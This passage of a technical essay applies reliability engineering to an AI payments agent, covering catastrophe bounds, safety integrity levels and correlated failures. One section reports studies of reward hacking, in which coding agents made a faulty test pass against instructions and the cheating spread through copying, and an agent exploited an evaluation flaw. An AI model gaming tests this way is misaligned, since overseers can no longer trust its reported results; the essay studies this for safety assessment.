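Suppose each of the payments agent's 525,600 decisions in a year carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{525{,}600} \approx 0.41.$$

This matches the earlier figure for serious errors, also one in a million per payment. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe rises to 99.5%. Spreading the risk evenly, as here, gives the lowest chance of catastrophe for a given average risk. If all of a year's risk fell on a single payment, the chance that year would be 53%. To keep the yearly chance to 0.1%, the risk per payment would have to be about one in 525 million.

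Adjusting the threshold after errors can't prevent the first catastrophe. The agent also can't monitor its risk and adjust its behavior, because people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues' negative result is that if the number of questions an agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in some situations the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to choose an action in another. With far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, because similar inputs must have similar risks, but the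 agent makes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero. This is a worst case, so it doesn't prove that any particular agent will fail. But a developer who expects an agent to ask less often over time must explain what makes its task easier than the worst case.

The positive result is that, under certain conditions, the agent can ask the mentor less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The mentor's action for one input must be nearly as safe for similar inputs, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. The agent must also know a family of rules that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A family with finite Littlestone dimension is simple enough even if an adversary chooses every input. Finite VC dimension is a less demanding condition, but it is sufficient only if the inputs are not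 too concentrated. The agent asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and uses the answers to test candidate rules. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor take for a similar input.

A corrupted supplier database would violate these conditions, because an invoice could still look familiar when the clerk's earlier answer was no longer safe to reuse. The result also compares the agent only with the mentor, so if the clerk would have approved the same disastrous payment, the agent counts as having done no worse. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding applications where no such mentor exists.

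### Why the total has to vanish

In most learning theory, an agent's regret, meaning its total shortfall against a benchmark, only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) requires the total itself to go to zero, so that the total chance of catastrophe vanishes.

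Suppose the clerk never causes a catastrophe, and the agent's chances of causing one, added up over T payments, come to 0.001√T. After one year the sum is 0.725, so the chance that a catastrophe has happened is about 52%. After four years the average risk per payment has halved, but the sum has doubled to 1.45 and the chance has risen to about 77%. The average error rate can therefore fall towards zero while catastrophe becomes almost certain. Under ACI, the average doesn't even fall to zero, because its target stays at 0.1%.

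A sum of risks can't shrink as the agent makes more payments. In the 2025 paper, the sum goes to zero as the planned length of the deployment, T, increases, because an agent with a longer deployment ahead must be more cautious from the first day. The algorithm asks for help when an input is further than T^(−1/(n+1)) from the relevant past answers, where n is the number of dimensions that describe an input. With ten dimensions, the distance limit is about 19% smaller for an agent planned to run for ten years than for one planned to run for one year. A company that extends a one-year deployment therefore can't simply reuse its original safety argument.

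The same paper also covers permanent harms that accumulate, such as repeated leaks of customer records. For these, it adds up the risk from every round, and Plaut and colleagues interpret the sum as the "total amount of irreversible damage". This sum must also go to zero.

The method isn't ready for practical use, as Plaut and colleagues say. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem. The number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely slower than T when n, the number of dimensions, is large. For ten dimensions and a year of payments, this is about 55% of all invoices, leaving out constant factors that could raise or lower the true figure.

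### The payments agent's errors

The 526 errors that the target allows in a year could include very different kinds of harm:

| Error | Does harm add up? | Is it limited? | Can someone undo it? | What to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment to a regular supplier | Yes, within the cash reserve | Yes, 500 euros | Yes, the supplier returns it | Error rate times cost, and the largest burst |
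| Payment to the wrong company | Only while staff can keep up | Yes, 500 euros | Yes, if staff recall it in time | Error rate times cost, and the largest burst |
| Payment to a fraudster | Only within the reserve or insurance | Yes, 500 euros | Only by replacing the money | The same, plus proof of insurance or reserves |
| Supplier's bank details sent to a stranger | Roughly | Hard to say | No | Expected number over the whole deployment |
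| Payment to a party under sanctions | No, penalties may escalate | No, fines can exceed the payment | No | Chance of even one |

The answers depend on the company. A business with little cash might not survive 20 outstanding payments, while a large one could absorb thousands. They also depend on who bears the loss. A two-week delay may matter little to the payer but a lot to a small supplier.

Putting errors into classes doesn't control how many fall into each. The 0.1% target would still be met if all 526 errors were payments to parties under sanctions. Some calibration methods give severe errors more weight, but they still control an average. The operator needs a separate safeguard for the errors that must never happen, such as a program that checks every recipient against the official sanctions list and blocks any payment to a party on it, however confident the agent is. The risk then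 depends on how often the agent attempts such a payment and how often the program fails to stop it.

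## Converting the rate into per-demand and per-hour targets

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for refineries work to numerical limits on dangerous failures, with a grade for each range. A busy agent falls under the limits on failures per hour, and a guaranteed error rate of 0.1% can be thousands of times too high for the lowest grade on that scale. The same rate may appear to meet a fairly good grade if a developer looks it up in the table for failures per demand.

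### The two scales of IEC 61508

The tables come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* explains that the level applies to a function, not to a system. The phrase "a SIL 2 agent" therefore has no meaning unless the function is specified.

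The unit of measurement depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists three modes. In low demand mode, the function has to act no more than once a year, and engineers state its average probability of dangerous failure on demand. In high demand mode, it has to act more than once a year, and in continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. For the last two modes, engineers state the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

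| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

These bands are from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) uses this approximation to explain SIL 4. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 will fail less than once in 10,000 years, or about 100 million hours.

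On the per-demand scale, the lower limit of the SIL 4 band is 10⁻⁵, and no one may claim a lower figure for a single system. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as requiring a probability below 10⁻⁵, which treats this lower limit as the upper one.

The limits will probably remain, because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, keeps the same floor on both scales. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. The draft mainly covers harm to people and the environment, but it can also be used where a failure would have serious economic consequences. For the payments agent, the scales are therefore a benchmark rather than a legal requirement.

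### Averages that come from a model

Both columns of the table contain averages, so the fact that ACI guarantees an average is not in itself a reason to dismiss it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that aviation also sets its limits on average probabilities, usually per flight hour.

For per-demand targets, the average is the expected share of time that the function cannot respond. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) lists the inputs to the calculation: how the components fit together, how often each one fails, how often one cause disables several, how often they are tested, and how long repairs take.

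Take a shut-off valve that can get stuck without anyone noticing. Suppose that it gets stuck at a constant rate λ of two failures per million hours, and that an engineer tests it once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. The chance that it is stuck is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λτ, or 1.75%, just before the next. The average is

$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{2} \approx 0.0088,$$

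which puts the valve in SIL 2. Yet for the last five months of every year, its chance of failing is above the 1% limit of that band. The standard allows for this, and a note to its definition describes the probability as a saw-tooth curve.

The valve's 0.88% is a prediction that an engineer computes before the valve goes into service, and it is wrong if valves of this type stick more often than the model assumes. The ACI rate of 0.1% is a limit on a count of errors. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds for any pattern of failures as long as the operator meets the theorem's conditions. But the engineer also knows how the valve's risk varies over the year and can halve the peak by testing every six months, whereas the ACI bound doesn't show how the agent's risk varies over time or how to lower its peak.

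A low error rate alone can't qualify software for a SIL under IEC 61508. The numerical bands apply to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis notes, but the standard classes every software failure as systematic, meaning that it comes from a design flaw and not from wear or chance. Software developers use more rigorous techniques as the level rises, instead of measuring failures, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). The draft third edition acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures can't in general be quantified, but it lets a developer claim the target figure after meeting all the other requirements.

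*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* defends the use of statistics for software, because the inputs may arrive at random even if the program always fails on the same ones. It also finds a mismatch on the demand scale, where the standard's average measures how often a function is unavailable. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer counts as available, so an agent that never goes offline could have an average of zero while repeatedly paying the wrong companies. The hourly scale fits better, because the standard's figure is the failure rate itself if failures arrive independently at a constant rate, but ACI guarantees neither condition.

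Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning models behave statistically, so an assessor should give a model's errors part of the budget for random dangerous failures. They add that the assessor has to weight the errors by importance, not just count them. The 2010 edition treats AI as a means of correcting faults and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above. The draft third edition sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft applies directly to the first class and with extra requirements to the second, but for the third it extends SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. A developer who wants a SIL for a function that depends on a language model would first have to establish the model's class.

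### The conversion

Putting an agent's error rate on the hourly scale takes three numbers:

$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = \text{actions per hour} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors that are dangerous}.$$

On the demand scale, the payments agent's error rate of 0.001 is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But that scale is for functions that act at most once a year, and this agent handles 525,600 payments a year, or 60 an hour. On the hourly scale, it makes 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 errors an hour, or about one every 17 hours. If every error were dangerous, this rate would be 6,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

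The rate is under the limit only if fewer than one error in 6,000 is dangerous, which means less than one dangerous failure in 11 years. SIL 2 requires fewer than one in 60,000, and each further level is ten times stricter. The theorem doesn't give the share of errors that are dangerous, and estimating it from operating records would be slow, because at 526 errors a year the company would need more than 11 years to collect 6,000.

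The hourly count has to cover the same actions as the denominator of the error rate. If the clerk takes a fifth of the invoices, the 0.125% rate applies to the 48 payments an hour that the agent makes alone, which again gives 0.06 errors an hour. Multiplying 48 by 0.1% would understate the figure by a fifth.

The result also depends heavily on volume. An agent with the same 0.1% error rate that makes one decision a week produces about 0.000006 errors an hour, which is within SIL 1 even if every error is dangerous. Under that assumption, the agent would exceed the SIL 1 limit if it made more than one decision every 100 hours. A company that doubles the number of invoices doubles the hourly rate of dangerous failures, although the percentages in the safety claim stay the same. Splitting the work among many copies of the agent would lower the hourly rate for each copy and make it look safer,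 without reducing the total harm. A safety claim should therefore set a maximum number of actions per hour for the whole deployment.

Engineers disagree about which failures count as dangerous. *Calculation of PFH*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes two readings. The first counts every failure that leaves a safety function unable to do its job. The second counts only failures that lead to a hazardous event, so it leaves out a fault that the system detects in time to bring the equipment to a safe state. If the agent tries to pay 49,900 euros and the bank blocks the payment, that is a dangerous failure on the first reading but not on the second. Either reading is defensible, but a developer who switches between them can make the share of dangerous failures look smaller than it is.

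Frequent demands also leave less time for repairs. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, a function receives one demand a week and takes 24 hours to repair, so there is about a 14% chance that a demand arrives during a repair. The payments agent receives an invoice every minute, so unless there is a way to pause it, the next invoice will arrive before anyone has fixed the fault.

A standard may let a developer report whichever measure makes the system look safer. For high demand functions, the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, lets engineers use either the probability of failure per demand or the failure rate per hour. The standard gives no guidance on choosing between them, according to a white paper from the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF. An assessor who receives a probability per demand should ask how many demands there are per hour.

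### A payment is not a demand

The 0.001 is a share of all payments, so it would be the wrong figure even on the per-demand scale. A demand is an event that calls for protection, such as excess pressure in a tank, so an ordinary invoice that the agent would pay correctly doesn't count.

Suppose the safety function is the rule that makes the agent ask when it is unsure. A demand on that function is an invoice that the agent would get wrong if it acted alone, and the function fails when the agent acts anyway. If the agent would get 1% of invoices wrong, there are 5,256 demands a year. A threshold that lets the agent act on 526 of them fails on about 10% of demands, which is the upper limit of SIL 1.

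Now suppose the company installs a better model that would get only 0.2% of invoices wrong, or about 1,051 a year. If ACI loosens the threshold until the agent again makes 526 errors a year, the asking rule fails on half of its demands. That is five times its previous failure rate, although the share of invoices paid wrongly is still 0.1%.

### Setting a much lower target

Instead of estimating what share of errors are dangerous, a developer could try treating every error as dangerous and lowering the target to match. The payments agent would then need an α of one in six million to meet the SIL 1 limit.

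The difficulty is the time it takes for the bound to mean anything. If the agent starts at its target, the margin in Gibbs and Candès's two-sided bound falls to α, so that the permitted rate is twice the target, after

$$T = \frac{1 - \alpha + \gamma}{\gamma\,\alpha}$$

decisions. The tighter upper limit for a cautious start, αT + (α + γ)/γ errors, reaches the same point after (α + γ)/(γα) decisions. With γ = 0.01 and 60 payments an hour, the results are:

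| Target rate α | Two-sided bound falls to 2α after | Upper limit for a cautious start falls to 2α after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 101,000 payments (10 weeks) | 1,100 payments (18 hours) |
| 1 in 1 million | 101 million payments (192 years) | 1 million payments (1.9 years) |
| 1 in 6 million | 606 million payments (about 1,150 years) | 6 million payments (11 years) |

A target of one in a million still permits an error at any time, including on the first payment, even if a cautious start makes the target look almost practical. For some harms, one error is too many. After that error, ACI would also require the clerk to handle every invoice for 1.9 years, because making up for it takes almost a million further decisions.

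A target this low also leaves ACI with few errors to learn from, since an agent that meets the target makes only about one error every two years. The company may well have replaced the model, the supplier database and the clerk before the second error occurs. Almost all the evidence that the threshold is safe would have to come from other sources.

### Whether an agent's demands can be defined

Rabanser and colleagues raise a more basic objection to borrowing these scales. Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. This definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. They argue that AI agents currently have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It may encounter web pages, tools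 and instructions that nobody listed during design, so there is no fixed distribution over which to calculate a failure rate. Its operating conditions also drift as software, data and users change.

The definition of failure matters. If the payments agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger while checking an invoice, then pays the right amount to the right company, ACI records a success. The operator could count the email as a separate action, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

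One reply is that a developer can declare the conditions in which the agent may work. Makers of automated vehicles already do this with an operational design domain, which specifies, for example, the roads and weather a vehicle may drive in. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) treats the domain as a significant influence on safety that an assessment must account for. According to the paper, matching the average driver in Germany would mean fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour, the same number as the upper limit of SIL 1.

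For the payments agent, the declared envelope might be euro invoices under €500 from suppliers on an approved list. An ordinary program, not the agent, would send everything else to the clerk. Rabanser and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they say existing standards are a reason to eventually formalise agents' operating conditions, and they see their own measurements as a first step towards doing so.

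An envelope limits which invoices the agent can see, but not how often each kind arrives, so a fraudster can stay inside it and send only the kind the agent gets wrong. ACI's error bound still holds because it assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs. The conversion to dangerous failures per hour does not, because it relies on the share of errors that are dangerous, which depends on the mix of invoices. If one error in 10,000 was dangerous last year, that is weak evidence about a year in which someone chooses the invoices on purpose. A developer can answer this objection by showing that the dangerous share stays below a limit for every invoice inside the envelope, which usually requires a safeguard outside the agent.

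### Network agents and the safeguard outside them

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of this kind for agents that configure computer networks. It counts a whole run as a failure if the agent breaks another customer's service, even if the agent completes its task, because the damage is an outage. For deployment, it calls for a probability of damage of around 10⁻⁵, in line with the "five nines" of reliability that network operators aim for.

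Per demand, 10⁻⁵ is the lowest failure probability anyone can claim under IEC 61508, but it is much less impressive as an hourly rate. If an agent changes the network once an hour, one damaging change in 100,000 is a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which just misses SIL 1. At ten changes an hour, the rate misses SIL 1 by a factor of ten.

Bracciale and colleagues tested agents on an emulated network that already carried other customers' services. They varied the agent's interface, from a raw command line to structured requests that software checks and can undo. On a task that involved changing a live customer's network, the agent failed all six times with the raw command line and succeeded all six times with structured requests. No run with any interface damaged another customer's service, even when the researchers injected faults.

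Each interface had only 20, 6 or 4 runs, depending on the task, so the absence of damage is weak evidence that the damage rate meets a target of 10⁻⁵. By the rule of thumb that Bracciale and colleagues use, 20 runs without damage are compatible with a damage rate of up to about 15%. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ would take around 300,000 such runs.

They also don't credit the agents alone for the result. The agents gave up on tasks they couldn't finish, and the network kept each customer's traffic separate, so a mistake in one customer's configuration couldn't spread to another's. A list of forbidden commands added to prevent damage made no difference, but they expect it to matter where customers share something that this separation doesn't protect, such as a common set of firewall rules.

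For the payments agent, the equivalent of that separation is the program that checks recipients against the sanctions list. This program is a much better candidate for a SIL than the agent, because its demands are easy to define. Each attempt to pay a party on the list is one demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains that, for functions like this, engineers combine the demand rate with the probability of failure on demand to find how often harm gets through. Suppose one error in 1,000 is such an attempt, which makes about 0.53 attempts a year, and the program misses 1% of them. About 0.005 illegal payments a year then get through, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. That rate is within the SIL 2 band, but the program's 1% failure probability is only SIL 1, and the agent has no SIL.

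ACI is useful here because it limits the number of demands on the safeguard. If the agent starts at its target and gets prompt feedback on errors, it can attempt at most 526 illegal payments in a year, even if every error is an attempted illegal payment. In that worst case, the safeguard would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 6,000 to keep illegal payments below the SIL 1 limit. The operator also has to report blocked attempts to ACI as errors, or the threshold won't tighten after them.

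The multiplication is valid only if the program's misses are independent of the agent's errors. Suppose both rely on the same supplier database, and a corrupted record lists a sanctioned party's account under an innocent company's name. Every time the agent pays that account, the program will check the company's name and let the payment through.

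## Checking whether failures cluster

Like the estimate for the sanctions check, the 41% yearly chance of a serious error is correct only if serious errors occur independently. In many AI systems they cluster, and an operator can measure how strongly.

### Why errors arrive together

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, add a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets one cause reach several pieces of software. For agents, the main possibilities are these:

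| What the errors share | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| One model behind many copies | Every copy misreads the same unusual invoice layout |
| An update | A new model version starts treating credit notes as invoices, in every office on the same day |
| A changed tool | The bank's software starts to expect amounts in cents, so every payment is 100 times too small |
| A bad input | The supplier database lists a wrong account number |
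| Imitation | Agents copy an earlier payment that nobody has yet recognised as wrong |

The model may be fine in several of these cases. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out that a changed tool format or an updated document collection can undermine an otherwise capable model.

Components from different suppliers can still share a weakness. According to a risk-assessment handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. In a 1998 event it describes at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Using two kinds of drive protects against a fault in either one, but both pumps contained similar packing. Likewise, two different models that read the same supplier database are both exposed to errors in it.

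Robotaxis have already failed together. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go cars froze at once in Wuhan, China, some of them on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). An operator that counted a stopped car as a safe deferral would have recorded none of these stops as errors.

Deferrals can cluster even when nothing in the system is broken. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a blackout that cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so some cars waited and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*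 (2025) notes that hundreds of frozen cars could become an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

The clerk who answers the payments agent could face the same overload. Suppose the clerk normally receives 12 invoices an hour and can handle 20. If bad data makes the agent defer every invoice, 60 arrive each hour, and 360 are waiting after nine hours. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. That shortens the queue, but it also removes human checks during outages, when many cars could make the same mistake.

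### Two copies of one model

Many companies have one agent check another's work, often using the same model with a different prompt. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how much independence this provides. Its main experiment had 18,000 missions on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had broken a hard rule. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

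In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran the same mid-sized open model, mistral-small-24b:

| | Second agent failed | Second agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 2,177 | 189 |
| First agent succeeded | 52 | 3,582 |

Both agents failed on 90.0% of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed. They failed together on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected from independent agents with the same failure rates.

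Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent can spoil the second agent's work. But in a smaller experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues had agents work without seeing one another's output, and two copies of the same model still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed. Giving one agent a different model weakened the association between their failures in every arrangement they tried. Whether that model came from the same vendor or another made no consistent difference, although they tested only one substitute of each kind.

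The 90% figure doesn't directly apply to an agent with a 0.1% error rate, because these agents failed on almost 40% of missions and the overlap tends to be smaller when failures are rare. In a secondary run with a stronger first agent, grok-4.5, the two agents failed on 1.7% and 5.9% of missions, and the overlap was 29%. Those agents ran different models, so we can't tell from this run what the overlap would be for two strong copies of the same model.

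Other studies also find that different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

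### Errors that agents copy

Agents can also pick up a fault from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at the tests and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

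In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Three rounds after the first copies appeared, 30% of agents were cheating where the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

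The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove that agents copied their neighbours, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random. Smaller experiments isolated the effect by changing only the record of teammates' work. A single cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Rejecting cheats helped less than expected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

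Agents didn't always copy the cheating they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and none of the agents in the large networks cheated on their second problem. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But cheating can also start without being planted. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the trick spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through messages.

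A wrong payment is usually a mistake rather than a trick, so it may spread less readily. It could still spread if the payments agent looks up how the company paid similar invoices before. With daily reconciliation, a wrong payment can stay in that record for a day, looking like an approved precedent. Marking it as wrong afterwards may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Deleting the entry might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

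### Measuring clusters in time

An operator can look for clusters in its own error log with the dispersion statistic. It divides the log into n periods, such as weeks, and compares the number of errors in each period, y(i), with the number expected, μ(i):

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y(i)-\mu(i))^2}{\mu(i)}.$$

Here p is the number of parameters the operator estimated to get the expected counts (1 for a constant rate). If errors are independent, φ is close to 1. The expected counts should follow the amount of work; otherwise a busy week will look like a cluster of errors.

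Pan and colleagues applied the statistic to 479 disengagements by self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, so it is closer to a deferral than to an error. They fitted a trend for each company, allowing for the miles driven each month. The dispersion was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. The values for Cruise and Zoox are about what independent events would give, but Waymo's and Pony AI's monthly counts varied two to three times as much.

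Correcting for clustering weakens the evidence that Waymo improved. Its disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2.1% a month. If the events were independent, that estimate would be 1.9 standard errors below zero, near the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction multiplies the standard error by √φ, about 1.4 here, which leaves the estimate only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Pan and colleagues therefore advise continuing to monitor Waymo rather than claiming it has improved. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the correction.

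A high value doesn't identify the cause. Pan and colleagues say it could come from changes in the fleet or its routes rather than from true clustering, and an operator would have to read the individual incidents to tell which.

If the payments agent's 526 errors were independent, the dispersion of its 52 weekly counts would fall between 0.65 and 1.42 in about 95% of years. If the errors came in batches of ten, the dispersion would be around 10. In the bad year, with all the errors in one week, it would be 526.

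The choice of period affects the result. The agent makes at most one payment a minute, so a one-minute period can contain only one error, and φ stays near 1 even during an unbroken run of failures. But monthly periods leave only 12 counts to compare. An operator should try several lengths, from an hour to a month.

ACI can also hide a shared cause. After an error, the agent may pass the next 900 or so invoices to the clerk, including those it would have got wrong. This spaces the agent's errors more evenly than chance would and can push φ below 1. The operator should therefore have the agent record what it would have paid on those invoices, and also count the wrong proposals that the clerk catches.

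### What a second copy is worth

Reliability engineers describe failures of duplicated equipment with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the copies. If each of two copies fails with probability Q, both fail with probability

$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2.$$

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. When failures are rare, the first term dominates unless β is tiny.

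Suppose the company adds a second copy of the payments agent to check every payment, and each copy alone would be wrong 0.1% of the time. If the copies were independent, both would be wrong on 0.0001% of payments. Now suppose instead that they overlap as the two Mistral agents did, so that both are wrong on 90% of the payments where either is. If x is the probability that both are wrong, then at least one is wrong with probability 2Q − x, so

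$$x = 0.9\,(2Q - x), \qquad x = \frac{1.8}{1.9}\,Q \approx 0.095\%.$$

This corresponds to a β of about 0.95.

| Overlap between the copies | Both wrong | Payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.0001% | 0.5 |
| 29%, as in the grok-4.5 run | 0.045% | 238 |
| 90%, as with two copies of one model | 0.095% | 498 |

With 90% overlap, the second copy is right in only 28 of the 526 cases the first copy gets wrong. Even with 29% overlap, joint errors are about 450 times as common as they would be if the copies erred independently. The check may do somewhat better than these figures, because two wrong copies can name different accounts, and the mismatch would stop the payment.

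β depends on what the components share, so a developer can't take a value from one system and apply it to another. The NRC's preliminary review of 341 common cause events found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units, and its handbook tells analysts to scale the usual parameters down by a factor of ten for such pairs. Nobody has comparable records for payments agents. A developer could estimate β by running both copies on the same invoices with known answers, including some with corrupted supplier data.

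Shared failures help when every agent in a chain has to succeed. In the Mistral missions, both agents succeeded 59.7% of the time, whereas independent agents with the same failure rates would have both succeeded only 38.1% of the time. If one copy of the payments agent reads invoices and another sends the money, each with a 0.1% failure rate, about 0.2% of payments would go wrong if their failures were independent, but only about 0.105% if their failures overlapped by 90%. When failures are positively correlated, multiplying the agents' success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain succeeds, which is cautious, but multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often an agent and its backup both fail, which is dangerous.

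### How many independent opinions

For larger groups, a convenient summary is the effective sample size, the number of independent votes or observations that would give an equally precise average. For n yes-or-no outcomes with an average pairwise correlation ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this from the variance of an average. The same calculation shows why adding clients with correlated claims reduces an insurer's risk only up to a point.

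Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

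Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

The same applies to an error log. If the payments agent makes 526 errors with a dispersion of 10, those errors provide about as much information on its error rate as 53 independent errors would.

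A large effective sample size doesn't rule out a total failure, however. Suppose that in any hour, each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of failing, and there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a shared fault stops them all. The correlation between any two agents is then only about 0.001, and the effective sample size is about 500. Yet the chance that all of them fail together at some point in a year is 0.9%, when it would be practically zero if they were independent. An operator has to look for such a fault directly, for example by listing what the agents share.

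### Fewer incidents, but larger ones

For a fixed average, clustering makes incidents rarer. Suppose a system makes 0.1 dangerous errors a year, or one every ten years on average. If they are isolated and independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is

$$1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If they come in clusters of ten, there are only 0.01 clusters a year, and the chance is

$$1-e^{-0.01} \approx 1.0\%.$$

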